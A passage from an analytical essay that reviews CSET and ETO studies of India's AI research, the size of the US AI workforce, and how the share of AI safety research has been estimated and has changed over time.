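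The brief argues that more collaboration would raise the quality and impact of Indian research, which may be true, but these numbers can't establish it. Strong researchers attract foreign partners, and a paper with authors in two countries has two sets of colleagues likely to cite it. The shortage of doctoral training may matter as much. In 2016–17, India produced 31 engineering master's graduates for every doctorate, compared with about six in the United States. For every 100 Indian students who earned engineering doctorates in India, another 21 earned theirs in the United States.

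The brief is more persuasive about India's strengths. Speech recognition accounted for 5% of India's AI papers, compared with 2% worldwide, and India produced about 9% of all papers on the subject. One explanation in the brief is that the country's many languages give researchers more to work on. India ranked eighth in AI patents, but only 3% of its patents were in transportation, the most common field worldwide at 24%.

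CSET's Country Activity Tracker shows research, patents and investment side by side, which is useful because a country's standing often differs between them, as India's does. None of them measures how good a country's AI systems are or the work that companies don't disclose.

### Two counts of the AI workforce

Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky's *The U.S. AI Workforce: Labor Market Dynamics* (April 2021) was the second of three CSET papers on American AI workers. It used a definition of the AI workforce from the first, Gehlhaus and Mutis's *The U.S. AI Workforce* (2021), which Rahkovsky reviewed but did not co-write. Gehlhaus and Mutis searched a Labor Department database of job tasks for keywords such as "machine learning" and "software", then went through the results by hand. They identified 54 occupations in four groups. Two groups are technical, one covers product roles such as project managers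 and designers, and one covers commercial work such as marketing and purchasing.

They counted everyone in these occupations, including people who had never worked on AI, because they wanted to know how many people could work on it with minor training. One example they give is aircraft mechanics, who could build or repair AI-enabled machines with some training. The total for 2018 was 14 million workers, or 8.9% of US employment. Fewer than 5 million were in the first technical group, which includes software developers and computer scientists.

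Gehlhaus and Rahkovsky used the definition to study how the supply of and demand for these workers had changed. According to a later summary by Murdick, the data came from Census surveys, official employment projections, and job market data from Burning Glass and LinkedIn. The AI workforce was about 9% of US employment in 2019. The third paper, *U.S. AI Workforce* (Gehlhaus, Koslosky and colleagues, 2021), found that it grew 21% from 2015 to 2019, compared with 6% for all workers. Official projections showed demand for AI occupations growing twice as fast as demand for all occupations from 2019 to 2029. The San Francisco Bay Area and the Washington, D.C. area had the most AI workers, while Seattle was among the places with the highest share.

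The most useful finding was that there was no general shortage to point to. In the summary of the report, CSET notes that demand for AI workers grew in line with demand for all US workers from 2015 to 2019. This seems to clash with the much faster growth in employment, but the two probably use different data, such as job postings for demand and Census surveys for employment. The picture also varied by occupation:

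- Employment and wages both rose very strongly for computer and information research scientists, which suggests that employers wanted more of them than they could find.
- For software developers and data scientists, there was evidence that existing training routes were meeting demand.
- There was no sign of a notable gap for project management specialists or user experience designers.

This approach is sensible because a real shortage should push up pay, while a large number of job advertisements may only reflect high turnover. The report also called for more recognition of routes into AI jobs that don't require a four-year degree. In ten company interviews for the third paper, however, many employers called certificates relevant, but none reported using them to hire AI workers.

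CSET kept the 54-occupation definition for several years, and a later update put the AI workforce at 10.4% of US workers in 2022. But CSET's study of China had already shown how broad this approach was. Murdick reports that a modified version of the definition classified over 30% of 6.8 million Chinese job postings as AI-related. Technical jobs made up 14% of all the postings, and only about a tenth of those used terms such as "machine learning" or "robotics", so about 1.4% of the postings were clearly for AI work.

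In April 2026 CSET introduced a much narrower category, the AI development job, which must contribute directly to building AI systems and require AI-specific knowledge. CSET includes a project manager on a technical AI team but not a cloud database administrator. Rathinam and Kinoshita (2026), in *Identifying the AI Development Workforce*, trained a classifier to find such jobs in 484.6 million US postings from January 2010 to February 2026. It found about 1.6 million, or 0.3%. In 2025 the share was 0.8%.

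They estimated the number of AI developers from job postings by assuming that AI development jobs make up the same share of an occupation's current employees as of its postings. About 52% of postings for data scientists were AI development jobs, so 100,000 data scientists would include about 52,000 AI developers. The total across all occupations was about 519,000 workers in March 2026, or 0.3% of US employment. No one has tested this assumption for AI jobs. The estimate is too high if new openings involve more AI than existing jobs do, which seems likely in a growing field.

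The classifier's accuracy is also less certain than the overall figure of 91.7% suggests. The test used only 108 postings, and the published rates imply that the classifier found 43 of 45 AI development jobs and wrongly included seven other postings. Almost half of the test postings were AI development jobs, compared with fewer than one in a hundred in the full data, so the precision on the test is a poor guide to how many of the 1.6 million postings were misclassified.

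These errors are still small compared with the effect of the definition. When applied to the same 2026 data, the old definition gives nearly 28 million workers, about 54 times as many as the new one. That is also twice the 2019 estimate of 14 million. Growth alone is unlikely to explain the increase, and part of it probably comes from the switch from Census surveys to online worker profiles.

The occupation count gives a rough upper range for how many people could move into AI work, which might be useful to a government planning training programmes. Estimating how many people can build AI systems now requires the narrower count. In the 2021 findings, the 21% growth covers millions of developers, managers and designers, most of whom probably did not build AI, so it is weak evidence about the growth of AI development itself. The apparent shortage of research scientists is a more secure finding,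 because it concerns a single occupation and doesn't depend on how the AI workforce is defined.

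## How large AI safety research is and how it was counted

In 2021, Rahkovsky and colleagues forecast the growth of AI research clusters and listed the five leading clusters in each of four areas of AI. Several of these clusters dealt with topics that people often include in AI safety research, though the study was not intended to measure that field. Interpretable machine learning, which tries to make a model's workings understandable to people, came first in general AI. The table shows who wrote the papers in four of the listed clusters.

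| Cluster | Place in its area | United States | European Union | China |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretable machine learning | 1st in general AI | 32% | 32% | 9% |
| Bias and fairness | 4th in general AI | 48% | 28% | 1% |
| Adversarial neural networks | 4th in computer vision | 36% | 15% | 24% |
| Imitation learning | 2nd in robotics | 44% | 22% | 9% |

The vision cluster probably covers attacks that fool image classifiers. Its name could also refer to generative adversarial networks, but another cluster covers those. Chinese authors wrote 37% of the papers across all the clusters flagged for extreme growth, but no more than 24% in any of these four. The list does not measure the size of safety research as a whole, which was the subject of a CSET brief the following year.

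### A first count from research clusters

Toner and Acharya (2022), in *Exploring Clusters of Research in Three Areas of AI Safety*, looked for research in three areas of AI safety on CSET's Map of Science. They defined AI safety as technical research on identifying and avoiding unintended behaviour in AI systems. They thank Rahkovsky and Autumn Toney for data support and cite the 2021 funding study for the clustering method.

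| Area | Aim | Example search terms | Clusters | Papers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Robustness | Prevent failures under attack or in unfamiliar conditions | "adversarial example", "safe exploration" | 3 | 6,154 |
| Interpretability | Understand how a model works | "explainability", "transparency" | 2 | 5,004 |
| Reward learning | Have a system learn its goal from people | "human feedback", "corrigibility" | 3 | 4,039 |

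The search found 42 AI clusters in which at least 5% of the papers contained one of the terms. Toner and Acharya then read 20 to 30 titles from each cluster and removed the clusters on other subjects. One of these was about spelling correction and had probably been included because "error correction" was a search term for robustness. For the remaining 13 clusters, they read the titles and abstracts of a random sample of papers and dropped five in which less than 40% of the papers seemed relevant. This left eight clusters with 15,197 papers.

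CSET's AI clusters held just over 1.9 million papers, and the eight safety clusters made up about 0.8% of them. But not every paper in those eight is about safety. In the largest, on adversarial examples (inputs designed to make a model fail), an estimated 96% of the 4,406 papers were relevant, or about 4,230. The same calculation for all eight gives about 12,700 relevant papers, or 0.67% of all the AI papers. The brief contains two different relevance estimates for each of two reward learning clusters, and using the lower ones gives 0.65%. This difference hardly matters, because each relevance estimate has a margin of error of ten percentage points.

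The share depends much more on the papers outside the eight clusters. The five rejected clusters, and one on superintelligence and the future of AI that the brief describes separately, would add only about 1,050 relevant papers and raise the share to 0.73%. But if one in 200 papers in all the other AI clusters were about safety, there would be another 9,400 or so, and the share would be about 1.2%. Toner and Acharya thought other clusters probably contained plenty of relevant work, so their conclusion that safety may be less than 1% of AI research is quite tentative.

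The choice of topics also affects the result. The brief left out bias and fairness, one of the leading clusters of 2021, but included imitation learning, in which a robot copies a demonstration. Toner and Acharya called its inclusion borderline because much of the work did not seem to aim at giving systems richer, more nuanced goals. Without the reward learning clusters, the weighted share would be about 0.5%.

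The United States published the most in all three areas. China's output grew quickly in robustness. The European Union was a close second in interpretability, which the brief tentatively links to the EU's data protection law and the debate over whether that law gives people a right to an explanation of automated decisions.

### A classifier for individual articles

For its Research Almanac, ETO instead classified articles one by one. Aiken, Dunham and colleagues (2024) point out in *Identifying Emerging Technologies in Research* that clusters do not correspond neatly to topics. Classifying individual articles avoids this problem, but it requires a definition precise enough for people to apply to a single title and abstract.

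ETO defines AI safety research as work on making AI systems do what they are meant to do in real-world use, with minimal harmful side effects. This covers robustness, explainability, alignment with human values, unwanted bias, monitoring, and testing systems where people will use them. Safety also has to be the article's main focus. A method for making an AI system follow utilitarian values would probably count, but an argument that utilitarianism is the right ethical theory for AI developers would not. A new way to train more accurate models wouldn't count either, even though accuracy has some bearing on safety.

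Although the definition is broad, it normally leaves out research agendas, studies of the safety field itself and most work on privacy-preserving machine learning, and policy research is less likely to qualify. Toner and Acharya's brief would therefore not count. The same may be true of *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), a widely cited paper that turned general concerns about AI into technical research problems.

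CSET staff applied the definition to 2,806 articles, according to the Emerging Technology Observatory. A second person independently labelled 256 of them using the same written definition, and the two labels matched 75% of the time.

The team then built 83 labelling rules, most of which looked for particular words, venues or years. ETO kept only rules whose labels were correct at least 74% of the time on a development set. Together the rules gave rough labels to a larger set that included 15,000 articles nobody had read. ETO then trained a statistical model on these labels and ran it on every English-language AI article in its corpus.

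On a validation set, 73.1% of the articles the model flagged were about safety (its precision), and it found 79.8% of all the safety articles (its recall). If these rates held everywhere, about 33,000 of the 45,000 flagged articles would be correct and the model would have missed another 8,000. The true total would then be about 41,000, close to the number flagged.

However, these rates can't hold across the whole corpus. The published scores imply that about 31% of the validation articles were about safety, and that the model wrongly flagged about 13% of the others. At that rate, it would label more than an eighth of all AI research as safety, but it labels only 2% or 3%. The validation articles must have been much harder to classify than ordinary AI papers, which makes sense because ETO drew some of them from safety-related conferences and workshops. The model's precision on the full corpus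 is therefore unknown and could be higher or lower than 73%.

The Emerging Technology Observatory credits Rahkovsky with linking articles and merging metadata in the corpus. The credits for a related open dataset also list Rahkovsky among the developers of CSET's classifiers as a group, so Rahkovsky may have worked on the safety classifier, but this is unconfirmed.

### Three editions of the count

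ETO has published three sets of figures on AI safety research, each covering six years. The first two are in *The state of global AI safety research* and *Still a drop in the bucket*. The third is in the Almanac's country tables, which give no overall total. However, ETO counts 11,829 safety articles with US authors and puts them at 21% of the total, which implies about 56,000 articles. The same calculation for ETO's figures on all AI research gives about 1.84 million articles, so safety made up about 3%.

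| Period | Safety articles | Growth | Share of AI research | US share | China's share | US share of top-cited | China's share of top-cited |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017–2022 | 30,000 | 315% | 2% | 40% | 12% | 58% | 20% |
| 2018–2023 | 45,000 | 312% | 2% | 30% | 12% | 44% | 18% |
| 2019–2024 | 56,000 (implied) | not given | 3% (implied) | 21% | 12% | 30% | 16% |

The rise from 2% to 3% may be smaller than it looks, because ETO's figure of about 1.2 million AI articles for 2017 to 2022 would make the first share 2.5%. These figures also don't show that safety research has grown from the 0.8% in Toner and Acharya's brief, because ETO includes more topics, covers more recent years and counts only English-language articles.

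A share pooled over six years is also a poor guide to the latest year. In *Whose Safety?*, a study of papers at ten AI conferences, Silva (2026) found that safety papers made up 3.1% of accepted papers from 2020 to 2025, almost the same as the newest Almanac share. Over those years, the yearly share rose from 0.5% to 6.4%.

The Almanac's country figures point to a smaller rise. Between 2019 and 2024, Chinese safety research grew by 365% and Chinese AI research by 119%, so safety's share of Chinese AI research slightly more than doubled. If growth was steady, that share went from about 0.9% to 1.9%. American safety research grew by 66% and American AI research by 35%, which would take the American share from about 4% to 5%. China was catching up, but safety was still a much smaller part of its published AI research than of America's.

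The news site Semafor reported on the first edition in April 2024, leading with the 2% figure and saying it raised questions about public and private priorities. It also reported that only 5% of American AI papers and 1% of Chinese ones were about safety. But its reporter thought 30,000 papers was a lot for such a young technology, and asked how many papers on car safety had appeared before the Model T. Nobody knows what share of research should be about safety, so the percentages cannot settle that disagreement.

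Semafor also pointed out that CSET had received more than $100 million from Open Philanthropy, a charity whose main backer is a prominent advocate of AI safety. This funding is not a strong reason to distrust this particular number, because such a funder might welcome evidence that the field is small, and ETO's broad definition makes it look larger.

### Why the American share fell

The US share of safety articles fell from 40% to 30% to 21% over the three editions. Some of the fall must come from changes in the data, so it is not enough to show that American researchers were losing their lead.

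The second edition implies about 13,500 articles with US authors from 2018 to 2023, while the third gives 11,829 for 2019 to 2024. American safety research was growing, so replacing 2018 with 2024 should have raised the total, but it fell by about 1,700. The most likely explanation is that ETO changed how it identifies authors' organisations in October 2025, between the two editions. ETO describes the new affiliation data as more accurate. Other revisions to the corpus may also have contributed.

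If the American total had stayed at 13,500, the US share in the third edition would have been about 24%. Some of the decline may therefore be real, and the growth rates within the third edition support this. From 2019 to 2024, safety research grew by 139% in Germany, 365% in China and 1,481% in India, compared with 66% in the United States. These rates are better evidence than a comparison of editions because they come from the same version of the data.

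The United States still leads among the top-cited safety articles, with 30% to China's 16%, almost entirely because it publishes more. About 13.9% of American safety articles are in the top-cited group, compared with 13.5% of Chinese ones.

### Chinese-language papers and company research

The Almanac leaves out articles published only in Chinese, so China's 12% is probably too low, though it is hard to say by how much. Toner and Acharya repeated their search with Chinese translations of their keywords, when CSET still had a large Chinese-language database, and found no additional clusters. That is mildly reassuring for robustness, interpretability and reward learning, but the check was informal, used data from 2021, and can't rule out Chinese-only papers scattered across other clusters.

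The count also misses research that companies keep private or publish only on their own websites, because the corpus covers journals, preprint servers and similar venues. This gap could be large. Robert Bosch, a German maker of car parts and appliances, ranks among the top ten companies, with 93 safety articles from 2019 to 2024. OpenAI and Anthropic do not, although both employ many safety researchers. Semafor argued that large technology companies were publishing less after the release of ChatGPT. If so, the count may understate the growth of safety research at the companies that build the most capable systems.

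### How broad the definition should be

Many people use "AI safety" to mean research on preventing catastrophes from very capable systems, which excludes an article about a biased credit-scoring model. ETO says it deliberately chose a broad definition to cover a range of plausible meanings, and that readers with a narrower one may have a different body of research in mind. This is fair, but it means that the 2% or 3% can't be used as an estimate of research on catastrophic risk, which must have a smaller share, perhaps much smaller.

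Many papers could be counted or left out depending on whether AI safety includes ethics. *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* (2025) used keywords and a language model to collect 6,442 papers on AI safety or ethics. Of these, 44.6% matched only safety keywords, 45.9% only ethics keywords and 9.5% both. The Emerging Technology Observatory (ETO) uses a definition of AI safety that includes some of the ethics papers, such as those on bias, but not the purely theoretical ones. Critics can test a narrower definition because ETO publishes its safety label for each article in the open database OpenAlex.

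Silva makes the opposite objection, that the usual idea of safety is too narrow because it treats racial discrimination as a separate problem. Only 8 of the 2,182 safety papers in the conference study mentioned race in their abstracts, and none named Black communities. The method partly explains this, since a language model had to assign each paper one main class and discrimination belonged under ethics. But a safety paper could still have mentioned race, so the near absence is informative.

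In conference counts, the definition of safety affects both the share of research counted and its growth. Silva limited safety to highly capable systems, classified ethics and the reliability of narrower systems separately, and found a share of 6.4% for 2025. Chalkidis and Søgaard (2026), in *Brainrot*, used a keyword search of leading machine learning and language conferences and included hate speech and factual accuracy in safety. Their share was about 12% in 2025, up from 9% in 2022. The two studies cover somewhat different conferences, but the broader definition gives nearly twice the share and much slower growth.

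Another 2026 count, of papers accepted at ICLR, ICML and NeurIPS, found the fastest rise. Safety papers went from 0.3% of the total in 2019 to 8.3% in 2026, a 25-fold increase. The exact multiple is unreliable because there were only nine safety papers in 2019, but the 744 in 2025 and 999 in 2026 are too many for the small base to explain the increase. The 2026 figure did not yet include NeurIPS. This count also used a language model and put ethics and fairness in a separate class. Its share for 2025 was 6.1%, close to Silva's.

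The Almanac shows a slower rise partly because it includes older research on robustness and bias, which was already sizeable in 2019. It also compares safety with all English-language AI research, including nearly 200,000 articles on AI in medicine, while the three conferences focus on developing machine learning itself. For readers mainly concerned about the most capable systems, the conference counts are a better guide to the trend, even though they leave out preprints, workshop papers and company reports.
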